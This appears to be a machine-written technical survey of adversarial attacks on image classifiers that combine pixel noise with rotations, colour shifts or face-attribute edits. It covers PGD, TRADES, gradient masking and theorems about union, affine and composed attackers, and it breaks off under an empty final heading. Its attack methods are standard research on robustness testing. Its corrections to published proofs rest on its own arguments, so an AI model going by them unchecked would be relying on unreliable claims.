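# Image classifiers under combined pixel noise and attribute changes: attacks, defences and what single-threat tests miss

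## The two kinds of perturbation and the ways an attacker can combine them

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier mislabels it while a person would still label it correctly. Researchers have studied adversarial examples for more than a decade, mostly allowing one kind of alteration at a time, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still rate neural networks far below human vision at resisting them. A real attacker has no reason to use only one kind of alteration, and a smaller body of work studies images that combine two.

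An attacker trying to fool a classifier that sorts photographs of faces by gender can change a photograph in two ways. One is to add faint noise that shifts each colour value by at most 3% of its range, which leaves the photograph looking the same. The other is to change an attribute, such as widening the smile. This change is visible, but it has no bearing on the person's gender. The attacker can also combine the two by widening the smile and then adding noise. *Robust Deep Learning Models against Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Attack* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) presents a combined attack of this kind, with a smiling face and a rotated handwritten digit as examples. For the face, the attack looks for an altered version that is easier to get misclassified, so that less noise is needed.

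### Pixel noise, and why a small rotation does not count as small

To a computer the photograph is a list of numbers $x$, one for each pixel (three in a colour image), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Pixel noise adds a small positive or negative amount to each entry. The usual limit on it is the $\ell_\infty$ ("l-infinity") norm, which is the largest absolute change to any single entry. The images within the attacker's reach then form a set, the $\ell_\infty$ ball around $x$:

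$$B(x,\epsilon)=\{x+\Delta : \|\Delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\}$$

The radius $\epsilon$, or budget, limits the size of the attacker's perturbation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most common choice is 8/255, or about 0.03. On MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels wide, researchers often allow 0.3.

Every pixel value may change by up to $\epsilon$ at once, but a larger change to even one value puts the image outside the ball, and a rotation changes some values by much more. Rotating an MNIST digit by three degrees (0.052 radians) moves a point ten pixels from the centre by about half a pixel. If the edge of a white stroke moves that far across a pixel, the value there changes by about 0.5, well over the budget of 0.3. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the same rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about five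 pixels, and wherever a sharp edge passes over a pixel, the value there changes by the full contrast of the edge. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) point out in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* that images close in pixel distance look alike, but the converse is not always true.

*Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) reports a test in which people compared pairs of image patches 256 pixels wide, one of them shifted. Participants judged the pair to be the same in 80.7% of responses when the shift was one pixel, 56.0% when it was two and 26.7% when it was five. A three-degree rotation moves the edges of such a patch by more than six pixels, so someone looking for the rotation would probably notice it. They would still name the object correctly, which is the relevant criterion for a classifier.

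A large enough ball would include the rotated images, as *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) acknowledges, but it would also include far too much else. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, from which no classifier can recover a label. There is also no ready-made distance that matches human perception. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) compared several candidates with human thresholds for translation, rotation, scale and lighting, and none matched people on all four.

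### Geometric, colour and object-level changes

Researchers therefore describe visible changes in units that suit each change. An attribute change alters a meaningful property of the image without changing the correct label. Its budget might be 30 degrees, or a range on a scale from a straight face to a broad smile.

Geometric changes move pixels by a known formula. Engstrom and colleagues rotate the image by an angle $\theta$ about its centre and then shift it, so that the pixel at $(u,v)$ lands at

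$$u'=u\cos\theta-v\sin\theta+\delta u,\qquad v'=u\sin\theta+v\cos\theta+\delta v$$

After a rotation and shift, pixels seldom land exactly on the image grid, so bilinear interpolation fills in each value with a weighted average of the four nearest pixels. The attack budget allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, or three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

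Colour changes leave the pixels in place and alter their values by a common rule. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) combines changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast with rotation and pixel noise. Colour changes also have exact formulas. Raising the brightness, for instance, can mean adding the same amount to every pixel value, so a brightness shift of 0.02 lies inside a noise ball of radius 8/255, while a shift of 0.2 lies far outside it. The two kinds of perturbation can therefore overlap, and they are distinct mainly at larger budgets.

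Gao and colleagues observe that geometric changes can be generated by an explicit formula, whereas object-level changes, such as a wider smile or a new hair colour, need a trained generative model to approximate one. To widen a smile, such an attribute editor typically encodes the face as a list of features, changes those tied to the smile, and decodes the result into a new picture.

How far one can trust a result depends partly on whether a formula or a learned editor makes the attribute change. With a formula, the experimenter knows exactly which images the attacker may use and can list a fine grid of them. With an editor, the budget is a number on a scale that the editor learned from annotated photographs. The editor also redraws the whole picture, so changing a smile may also change the skin, lighting or background, and experiments are needed to check whether the edited face keeps its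 label.

### Attack, training and measurement

A threat model is the stated set of changes that an attacker may make to an image. Once it is fixed, attack and defence become two halves of one formula, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of the field:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

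In the formula, the loss $L$ measures how badly the network with parameters $\theta$ does on the altered image $x+\delta$, whose correct label is $y$. The inner maximum is the attack, a search through the allowed changes $S$ for the one that raises the loss most. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the result over images and labels from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum is the defence, which adjusts the parameters until the loss is low even on the worst altered images. Adversarial training does this in practice by attacking each batch of training images and then updating the network on the attacked versions. For combined attacks, Gao and colleagues keep the formula and change only the inner search, which then covers images with both an attribute change and noise.

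For pixel noise the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). One step of it is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each entry would increase the loss. The attacker keeps only the sign, moves every entry by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, then applies the projection $\Pi$, which clips any entry outside the ball back to its edge. Suppose an entry starts at 0.500, the budget is 0.031, the step is 0.007, and the sign stays positive. The entry moves to 0.507, 0.514, 0.521 and 0.528. The fifth step would take it to 0.535, so the projection clips it to 0.531.

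PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst image, because the loss has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found peaks of very similar height, so they trusted it as a stand-in for any gradient-based attack. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still treats PGD with random restarts as the reference attack for $\ell_\infty$ noise.

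Gradient search is less reliable for rotation. Engstrom and colleagues found that the loss, as a function of angle and shift, has many local maxima where gradient steps get stuck. They instead tried a grid of 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, or 775 versions of every image. This is feasible because the change is described by only three numbers, the angle and the two shifts. A combined attack therefore often uses two quite different searches, and if either is weak, the defence looks more robust than it is.

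Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. Nobody can check every image in a ball, so experimenters count the images on which their attacks fail. Salvatore and colleagues point out that this figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed. They therefore use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

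Robustness usually costs clean accuracy. TRADES, a training loss that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed, makes the price adjustable:

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in A(x)}L(f(x),f(x'))\Big]$$

Here $A(x)$ is the set of images that the attacker can make from $x$. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second term penalises differences between the predictions on the altered and original images, without using the true label. The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments with a budget of 0.031, increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. A very large $\beta$ favours a classifier that gives every image the same answer, which is useless even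 though no attack can change its output.

Some defences look robust only because of gradient masking, in which the classifier's gradients give the attacker no useful direction, so PGD fails even though adversarial examples lie close by. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. They also listed warning signs: a single large step beats many small ones, an attack without access to gradients beats one with it, or an attack with an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero. Six years later, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still listed gradient masking among the most common reasons why a defence seems to work and then breaks.

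PGD can also overestimate the robustness of networks trained with TRADES. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and changed only the random seed. A normal run scored 24.4% against ten steps of PGD and 20.3% against AutoAttack. A bad run scored 28.7% against PGD but only 10.4% against AutoAttack. Choosing between them by PGD alone would therefore favour the bad run, even though it is about half as robust under AutoAttack.

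In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) used gradient-based attacks to train MNIST networks against three kinds of bounded pixel change together. The networks learned to resist $\ell_\infty$ noise, but their apparent resistance to the other two kinds was largely due to gradient masking, and accuracy was only about 50% under attacks that did not rely on gradients.

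### Three combined attackers

Write $T(x;a)$ for the image after an attribute change of size $a$, and $P$ for the set of sizes within the budget, say all rotations up to 30 degrees. An attacker limited to noise can reach $A_{\text{noise}}(x)=B(x,\epsilon)$, and one limited to attribute changes can reach $A_{\text{attr}}(x)=\{T(x;a):a\in P\}$. The literature combines these in three ways:

$$A_{\text{union}}(x)=A_{\text{noise}}(x)\cup A_{\text{attr}}(x)$$

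$$A_{\text{affine}}(x)=\bigcup_{0\le s\le 1}\ \bigcup_{a\in sP}B\big(T(x;a),(1-s)\epsilon\big)$$

$$A_{\text{comp}}(x)=\bigcup_{a\in P}B\big(T(x;a),\epsilon\big)$$

If the limits are 30 degrees of rotation and pixel noise of 8/255, the union adversary can use either rotation or noise on each image, but not both. The affine adversary, which Tramèr and Boneh introduced, splits a single allowance between the two, so an even split allows up to 15 degrees of rotation and noise of up to 4/255. The composition adversary can use both in full, rotating the image by up to 30 degrees and then adding noise of up to 8/255 to the rotated image.

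The union remains the usual setting for work on several threats, and *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) defines robustness to multiple threats this way. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) argues for composition. It objects that the affine adversary is unreasonably weak, because a person cannot tell a fully rotated image from the same image with full noise added. That seems right about what an attacker could do unnoticed. The affine adversary's shared budget is still useful, because when an affine attack does more damage than a union attack, the extra damage cannot come from using two full budgets.

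With rotation, an attacker gains nothing by adding the noise first, because every resulting image already belongs to $A_{\text{comp}}$. Bilinear interpolation takes weighted averages, so rotating a noisy image gives the rotated image plus averaged noise, and an average of numbers no larger than $\epsilon$ is no larger than $\epsilon$. Chains of colour changes have no such general rule, and the attack by Hsiung and colleagues searches for the best order.

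### What the sets imply about accuracy

The three sets nest. Setting $s=0$ or $s=1$ in the affine set gives back the noise set and the attribute set, so it contains the union. Each of its members uses no more than the full budget on either side, so the composition set contains it in turn. Now count the test images that a classifier labels correctly across the whole composition set. It must also label each of them correctly across any smaller set inside it. Writing $R$ for robust accuracy,

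$$R_{\text{comp}}\le R_{\text{affine}}\le R_{\text{union}}\le\min(R_{\text{noise}},R_{\text{attr}})$$

Robust accuracy under composition can therefore never exceed the lower of the two single-attack figures. This follows without experiment, but it assumes that the attacker can choose no attribute change and get the original image back. Rotation by zero degrees satisfies this assumption. An attribute editor often does not, because it tends to return a slightly different face even at the original setting. The attacker must then be allowed to skip the editor, or robust accuracy under composition can exceed robust accuracy under noise alone.

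How far accuracy can fall below that ceiling depends on how the attacks are combined. Every image lost to the union adversary is also lost to at least one of the single attacks, so if those attacks leave 90% and 80% of images correct, the union leaves at least 70%. Composition has no lower bound above zero. Suppose a classifier gives every test image a score of 1 and errs when the score drops below 0, and that noise and rotation can each lower the score by 0.6. Either attack alone leaves the score at 0.4 or higher, so the classifier makes no mistakes, but both together can lower it to -0.2 and make the classifier get every image wrong. Theorists have proved in simple statistical models that combining attacks can be strictly worse for the defender, but the size of the gap for a real network has to be measured.

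Networks with similar accuracy under each kind of perturbation alone can differ widely when the two are composed. Rowe and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on the union of noise and rotation with translation, and another by alternating among noise, rotation with translation, and the two composed. The first network's accuracy was 50.7% under noise and 77.4% under rotation with translation, while the second's was 49.5% and 76.0%. Under composition, accuracy fell to 14.3% for the first and 35.3% for the second.

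Measured accuracies can violate the inequality. For an undefended MNIST classifier, the same study reports 0.19% accuracy under rotation and translation alone but 2.13% under the union of those with PGD noise. True robust accuracy cannot be higher under the union. The likely cause is that the union attack keeps whichever candidate has the higher loss, and a higher loss does not always mean a wrong label. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that measured accuracy depends on the attack as well as the network.

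### The label must survive

All of this assumes that no allowed change alters the correct label. Otherwise, a classifier could be marked wrong for a correct prediction. Whether a change preserves the label depends on the task. Widening a smile doesn't affect the correct label for a gender classifier, but it may for a smile detector. The size of the change can also matter, since a 6 rotated by 30 degrees is still a 6 but becomes a 9 at 180 degrees.

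Pixel noise can also break the premise that a perturbation leaves the true label unchanged. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state this premise using an imaginary oracle that knows the true label of any input, and then use a panel of people in its place. They made MNIST images that stayed within the usual noise budgets but aimed to change what a person would see. At $\epsilon=0.3$, 21% of the images from an automatic method and 26% of the handmade ones changed the label that people gave. At $\epsilon=0.4$, the shares were 37% and 88%. One network had a mathematical proof of 87% accuracy at this larger budget, but it agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade images. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the network would keep the original label even on images that had become a different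 digit.

Composing the two perturbations makes it harder to satisfy the premise that the label stays the same. The label has to hold throughout the noise ball around every face the editor may produce, including faces that the editor has already made a little harder to recognise. The premise can therefore fail even if the noise alone and the wider smile alone each leave the original photograph recognisable.

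## What can be proved in simple models

For a linear classifier, we can calculate exactly how much lower accuracy is under composition than under the union by adding up the effects of the individual attacks.

### Two costs and one margin

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and answers with the sign of the total:

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sign}(h(x)),\qquad h(x)=w^\top x+b$$

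If the labels are $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, the margin $y\,h(x)$ is positive when the classifier is correct. An attack succeeds if it pushes the margin below zero.

Pixel noise can change every pixel separately. The attacker lowers the pixels whose weights favour the correct answer and raises the others, each by the full $\epsilon$, so pixel $i$ takes $\epsilon|w_i|$ off the margin. The total is

$$C_{\text{noise}}=\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|=\epsilon\|w\|_1$$

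An attribute change gives the attacker less freedom. Suppose that it moves the image along one fixed direction $v$, so that $x$ becomes $x+av$ with $|a|\le r$. A brightness shift is the case in which every entry of $v$ is 1. The attacker chooses only the number $a$, and the most that it can take off the margin is

$$C_{\text{attr}}=r\,|w^\top v|$$

Suppose a linear classifier for 200-pixel images gives 114 pixels a weight of +0.1 and the other 86 a weight of −0.1. Noise of up to 0.03 per pixel can reduce the margin by $0.03\times 20=0.6$. Under a brightness shift most of the weights cancel, leaving $w^\top v=2.8$, so a shift of 0.25, about eight times as large as the noise, can reduce the margin by only slightly more, 0.7.

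Now suppose that the image has a margin of 1.0. The union adversary picks the more harmful attack, the brightness shift, which leaves a margin of 0.3. The affine adversary gives a share $s$ of its budget to brightness and the rest to noise, which removes

$$0.7s+0.6(1-s)$$

This is a weighted average of the two reductions in the margin, so it never exceeds 0.7, and the classifier again gets the image right. The composition adversary reduces the margin by $0.7+0.6=1.3$, to −0.3, and the classifier gets the image wrong.

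Only composition makes the classifier mislabel images with margins between 0.7 and 1.3. If a tenth of the test images lie in that band, accuracy is ten percentage points lower under composition than under the union. The band's width, 0.6, equals the smaller of the two attacks' margin reductions, so composition adds little when either reduction is close to zero.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

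The example takes the weights as given. Whether a classifier could choose better weights depends on the data, and most of the theory uses a data model from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier sees $d+1$ features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,1)$$

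The strong feature $x_0$ matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each weak feature is a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the label. With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, the sign of one weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Averaging the weak features gives over 99% clean accuracy whenever $\eta\ge 3/\sqrt d$.

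Noise with a budget of $2\eta$, here 0.06, moves the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, the mean for the other class, and this classifier's accuracy falls to 0.1%. The strong feature, $x_0$, barely moves, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays at 95%.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has accuracy of at most $\delta p/(1-p)$ under this noise. With $p=0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under the noise. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, a classifier must predict against the strong feature when the weak ones disagree with it, and the attacker can make them disagree.

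Training determines which features a classifier uses. For the support vector machine, a standard linear method, ordinary training provably gives over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% accuracy against the noise when $\eta\ge4/\sqrt d$ and $p\le0.975$. Adversarial training gives accuracy $p$ both on clean inputs and against the noise.

### Noise and movement pull in opposite directions

Tramèr and Boneh add spatial changes to this model by placing the features on a grid. The weak features all have the same distribution, so a rotation or translation matters only because it moves $x_0$. Tramèr and Boneh model it as a swap that sends $x_0$ to one of $N$ positions. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give $N=7\times7=49$. They also let $x_0$ vary around $y$ instead of being exactly +1 or −1, so that its value does not reveal its position.

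A classifier can resist the swap by ignoring all $N$ positions and averaging the weak features elsewhere, but noise then defeats it. It can resist the noise by relying on $x_0$, but then a swap defeats it. Their Theorem 2 rules out a good compromise. For noise of $2\eta$ and a spatial budget of $N$, every classifier, linear or not, satisfies

$$\tfrac12\big(\text{error under noise}+\text{error under movement}\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12-O(1/\sqrt N)$$

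A classifier that gives every image the same label has an error of 1/2 under both, so for large $N$ no classifier does much better.

The proof builds two attacked images that look alike but have opposite labels. The first is labelled +1. Noise makes its weak features look like those of class −1, while its strong feature still points to +1. The second is labelled −1, and its weak features point to −1 without any attack. The spatial attacker swaps its strong feature with one of the $N$ weak features that happens to lie near +1. Among 49 numbers with a spread of 1, there is almost always such a feature. Both images now have a feature pointing to +1 in the strong position and weak features pointing to −1. The classifier can hardly distinguish them, so improving its accuracy on one lowers its accuracy on the other, and its accuracies under the two attacks add up to roughly 100%. The term $O(1/\sqrt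 N)$ covers the remaining difference between the two distributions.

Tramèr and Boneh estimated the bound numerically by simulating 100,000 samples for $N=49$ and $d\ge200$, with $\eta=2/\sqrt d$. Two different classifiers can keep the error below 10%, one under noise and the other under movement, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

The theorem concerns robustness to the two attacks applied separately, but it also limits how much further composing them can reduce the best achievable accuracy. Accuracy under the union cannot exceed the average of the two single-attack accuracies, which is at most 57.5% here. The constant classifier keeps 50% even under composition, so the best achievable accuracy falls by at most 7.5 points from the union to composition. In this model, most of the loss comes from having to resist both attacks even when they are applied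 separately, although a particular classifier can lose more than that when they are composed.

### When splitting a budget helps the attacker

In the brightness example, the affine adversary gained nothing over the union adversary. Claim 3 of Tramèr and Boneh gives the general result for two kinds of noise, such as $\ell_\infty$ noise and noise with a limit on the total change ($\ell_1$). If a classifier is linear, the affine adversary defeats exactly as many images as the union adversary, whatever the data. This is again because the affine attack's greatest effect on the classifier's score is a weighted average of the greatest effects of the two separate attacks, so it can't exceed the larger of them. The claim extends to networks that are approximately linear within the noise balls around the images.

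It fails for other non-linear classifiers, as an example in the same data model shows. Suppose a classifier uses only the sign of $x_0$ and adds a weighted sum of the weak features. Once an $\ell_1$ attacker has flipped the sign, changing $x_0$ further has no effect, which helps the classifier keep more than 60% accuracy under the union of $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise. But an affine attacker can use two thirds of the $\ell_\infty$ budget to cancel the average shift of every weak feature towards the label, and a third of the $\ell_1$ budget to set $x_0$ to zero. The resulting input contains no information about the label, so no classifier can do better than 50%.

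When noise is combined with movement, however, the affine adversary gains even against a linear classifier. Theorem 4 shows that it causes strictly more errors than the union if the spatial budget is $N>2$ and the classifier's weights are all positive, with the largest on the strong position.

The proof constructs an image that only the affine adversary can defeat. Swapping $x_0$ with $x_i$ lowers the score by

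$$(w_0-w_i)(x_0-x_i)$$

Margins here are in units of $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, the most that noise can remove. The image has a margin of 1.1, and its most damaging swap, with $x_1$, removes 1.0. Noise alone or movement alone therefore leaves a margin of 0.1. The attacker needs only two of the $N$ positions for that swap, the original position and position 1, which use $2/N$ of the spatial budget. With $N=49$ that is 4%, which leaves 96% for noise that removes another 0.96. The margin drops to −0.86, close to the −0.9 that full composition would reach.

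So the difference lies in how damage grows with budget. Half of a brightness shift does half the damage to a linear score, whereas a small spatial budget can be enough for the worst swap. Let $D(s)$ be the most that an attribute change can remove with a share $s$ of its budget. The affine adversary then removes

$$\max_{0\le s\le1}\big[D(s)+(1-s)\,C_{\text{noise}}\big]$$

Suppose the attribute change in the first example reduced the margin by its full 0.7 at a tenth of its range. The affine adversary could then remove $0.7+0.9\times0.6=1.24$, enough to misclassify the image with a margin of 1.0. Real rotations may behave this way, because the highest of the many local maxima that Engstrom and colleagues found need not lie at the edge of the budget.

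Theorem 4 shows that the gap exists but not how large it is. Its proof needs only one suitable image and others very close to it, and together these could be a tiny share of the data. The affine attacks that Tramèr and Boneh ran on trained networks are better evidence of the gap's size.

### No linear classifier beats chance under composition

Rowe and colleagues use the version of the data model in which $x_0$ is exactly +1 or −1, and they count $d$ features including $x_0$. They give both attacks their full budgets, so the attacker can swap $x_0$ into any of $N$ positions and then add noise of $2\eta$. They prove in Theorem 4.1 that if $\eta\ge1/\sqrt d$, $d\ge24$ and $N=d/8$, no linear classifier $\mathrm{sign}(w^\top x)$ exceeds 50% accuracy against this combined attack. With $\eta=3/\sqrt d$, a linear classifier can have over 99% accuracy on the same data without an attack.

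Their proof first works out what the best linear classifier must look like and then bounds its accuracy, but a shorter argument reaches the same place. Let $m$ be the smallest weight, ignoring sign, among the $N$ positions that $x_0$ can reach. The attacker moves $x_0$ there, so it adds at most $m$ to the margin, and noise takes $2\eta m$ back. The other $N-1$ positions all have weights of at least $m$. Noise reverses the lean of their features, so each of them now lowers the average margin by at least $\eta m$. Features elsewhere can only lower it further. The average margin is therefore at most

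$$m\big(1-2\eta-(N-1)\eta\big)=m\big(1-(N+1)\eta\big)$$

If $(N+1)\eta\ge1$, the average margin is zero or negative. The random part of the margin is symmetric about its average, so the classifier is right at most half the time. When $x_0$ points to the wrong class, the average margin is even lower.

The published proof has a sign error in its last step, which gives $N+3$ instead of $N+1$. At the smallest allowed lean, $\eta=1/\sqrt d$, the theorem needs $d$ to be at least 47, not 24. For example, with $d=24$, $N=3$ and $p=0.95$, a classifier that adds up the three reachable features keeps about 53% accuracy under composition. The theorem holds as stated in the more interesting case of $\eta\ge3/\sqrt d$.

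Under the corrected condition, the attacker also needs far less movement than the theorem's $N=d/8$. For an image the size of an MNIST digit, $d=784$ and $3/\sqrt d$ is about 0.107. The theorem assumes 98 reachable positions, but nine are enough to satisfy $(N+1)\eta\ge1$, and shifting the image by at most one pixel horizontally and vertically gives nine.

A linear classifier has one fixed weight for each position, so it cannot adjust when a strong feature moves. Rowe and colleagues point out that deeper networks may do better, and their best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under composition stayed well above the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The theorem also does not compare composition with the union. In a nearly identical model, Theorem 2 of Tramèr and Boneh shows that every classifier's accuracy is limited to close to 50% under the union, so one cannot attribute the whole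 drop from 99% to combining the attacks.

### Does robustness to rotation cost robustness to noise?

Swaps reduce the accuracy of a classifier that relies on the strong feature. Rotation could also disturb the weak features, as it does in a model from *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021). In this model, rotation leaves the strong feature unchanged, like the centre pixel of an image. The weak features tend to follow a fixed pattern of plus and minus signs, which rotation shifts. The rotation is random, not chosen by an attacker. When the strong feature predicts the label only slightly better than chance, the best classifier for upright images is at least 97% accurate on them but at most 85% accurate after rotation.

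Write $A$ for accuracy under noise of $4/\sqrt d$ and $S$ for accuracy on randomly rotated images. Their Theorem 2 amounts to

$$S\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-A)$$

The inequality is correct, but it allows both accuracies to be high when $p$ is close to 1, contrary to what Kamath and colleagues conclude. A classifier that uses only $x_0$ has accuracy $p$ on both tests, because neither noise nor rotation changes the sign of $x_0$. With $p=0.95$, its accuracy is 95% under both noise and rotation, which is exactly what the bound allows.

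The bound is severe only when $p$ is close to 1/2, where a classifier with 97% accuracy on rotated images has about 3% accuracy under noise. But no classifier could then have much more than 50% accuracy under noise, because the attacker can cancel every weak feature and leave only $x_0$. The supplement to *Can we have it all?* draws a stronger conclusion by letting $p$ approach 1/2 while accuracy under noise approaches 100%, but these cannot both happen.

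In this model, any classifier that is robust to noise is also robust to rotation. The noise budget is large enough to turn the pattern of an upright image into that of a rotated one, so accuracy on rotated images is never lower than accuracy under noise. The remaining trade-off is the one between accuracy and noise robustness from Tsipras and colleagues, measured on rotated images.

In the supplement to *Can we have it all?*, Kamath and colleagues also report a trade-off in trained networks. When they added random rotations of up to 180 degrees to the adversarial training of a CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on rotated images rose from 32.5% to 53.9%, but accuracy under PGD fell from 45.1% to 33.1% and clean accuracy fell from 79.6% to 54.3%. Accuracy under PGD was 57% of clean accuracy without the rotations and 61% with them, so the network had become worse at recognising images in general rather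 than more sensitive to noise.

Xie and colleagues, who study colour changes, give a sounder argument for a conflict. They extend the analysis of linear classifiers to networks by replacing the weights $w$ with the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the image. For small budgets, the effect of noise depends on the overall size of $g$, and the effect of colour changes depends on the part of $g$ that lies along colour directions. They then require the network to keep a minimum response in a direction that matters for the task. If that direction partly overlaps with the colour directions, a network that ignores colour needs a larger gradient overall, which makes it more vulnerable to noise.

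A two-pixel example shows this. Suppose that a change of $(2,1)$ in the image must raise the score by 1. The weights $(0.5,0)$ achieve this, and noise can then change the score by at most $0.5\epsilon$, while a brightness shift of $r$ changes it by $0.5r$. The weights $(1,-1)$ also achieve it and cancel the brightness shift, but noise can then change the score by up to $2\epsilon$, four times as much.

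The second set of weights can still be better when the attacks are combined. With $\epsilon=0.03$ and $r=0.2$, the combined effect of noise and brightness is 0.115 for the first set and 0.06 for the second. The second set, which ignores brightness, does better here whenever $r$ is more than three times $\epsilon$. A conflict between the two single attacks therefore does not determine which classifier does best when an attacker combines them.

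The theorem of Xie and colleagues does not cover the $\ell_\infty$ norm, although the two-pixel example uses it and shows the same effect. A more serious limit is that the analysis holds only for small changes. A brightness shift of 0.2 or a rotation of 30 degrees may be far too large for one gradient to describe how the network responds.

### Exact invariance removes the extra cost

If a classifier gives an image and its transformed versions the same answer, composition is no stronger than noise alone. Let $T$ be a transformation that only rearranges pixels, such as a quarter turn, and suppose that $f(Tx)=f(x)$ for every possible image, noisy ones included. Then

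$$f(Tx+\Delta)=f\big(T(x+T^{-1}\Delta)\big)=f(x+T^{-1}\Delta)$$

Rearranging the noise does not change its largest entry, so $T^{-1}\Delta$ is still within budget. As Kamath and colleagues observe, every successful combined attack on an exactly invariant classifier therefore corresponds to a successful noise attack on the original image. They note that the relationship is subtler when invariance is only approximate. Invariance is usually approximate, because a rotation by 30 degrees needs interpolation and pushes the corners out of the frame, so no rearrangement of the pixels can undo it.

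The value of invariance then depends on how it affects accuracy under noise. In the model of Rowe and colleagues, a linear classifier that ignores the position of $x_0$ must give all reachable positions equal weight, and noise alone reduces its accuracy to 50% or less. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* that invariance helps in neural networks. They use layers whose output rotates with the image, and prove that under certain conditions the gradient has the same size at every rotated copy of an image. This makes the network equally sensitive at all angles but does not by itself reduce its sensitivity.

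Wang and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. A ten-layer network built entirely from such layers kept 65.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD, without adversarial training. But the budget was 0.01, about a third of the usual 8/255, and they used only gradient attacks, which gradient masking can defeat. The arrangement of the layers also mattered, since a network with one rotation layer followed by ordinary ones lost almost all its accuracy under PGD at the larger budgets they tried. They did not test rotation and noise together.

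### A feature swap is only a rough model of rotation

A real rotation moves all the pixels and keeps neighbours together, whereas a swap exchanges two values and leaves the rest in place. Most image networks apply the same small filters at every position, so they can recognise an edge or an ear that has moved by three pixels, which a linear classifier with fixed weights cannot. The linear theorems therefore probably overstate the harm from movement in this respect. They may also understate it, because faint texture in a photograph has a direction and a position, and rotation can disturb it in a way that is impossible with the interchangeable weak features of Tramèr and Boneh.

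Tramèr and Boneh caution that such data are much simpler than real images and are not necessarily evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. They hypothesize that current networks are vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the weak features. If so, the mechanism might carry over to photographs, but ceilings such as 50% and 57.5% are specific to the simple model. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) still lists a theory of trade-offs among several kinds of robustness as an open problem, along with stronger attacks that combine perturbation types.

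None of the theorems covers an attribute editor. If a face moved along a straight line in pixel space as the smile setting increased, the term $r|w^\top v|$ would apply to a linear classifier, with $v$ as the direction of the smile. But an editor redraws the face through a non-linear network, so a small change in the setting may cause most of the harm that the full change would. An affine adversary could then gain from splitting its budget, as it does with the swap.

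## Experiments with rotation, translation and pixel noise

The theorems show that movement and noise can do more harm together than apart, but only experiments can measure how much more they harm a trained network. Rotation and translation suit such experiments especially well, because a grid search over the angle and the two shifts comes close to what an ideal attacker could achieve. A grid search over pixel noise is infeasible, because a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 entries and trying even two values for each would take $2^{3072}$ images.

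### How close a grid comes to the worst case

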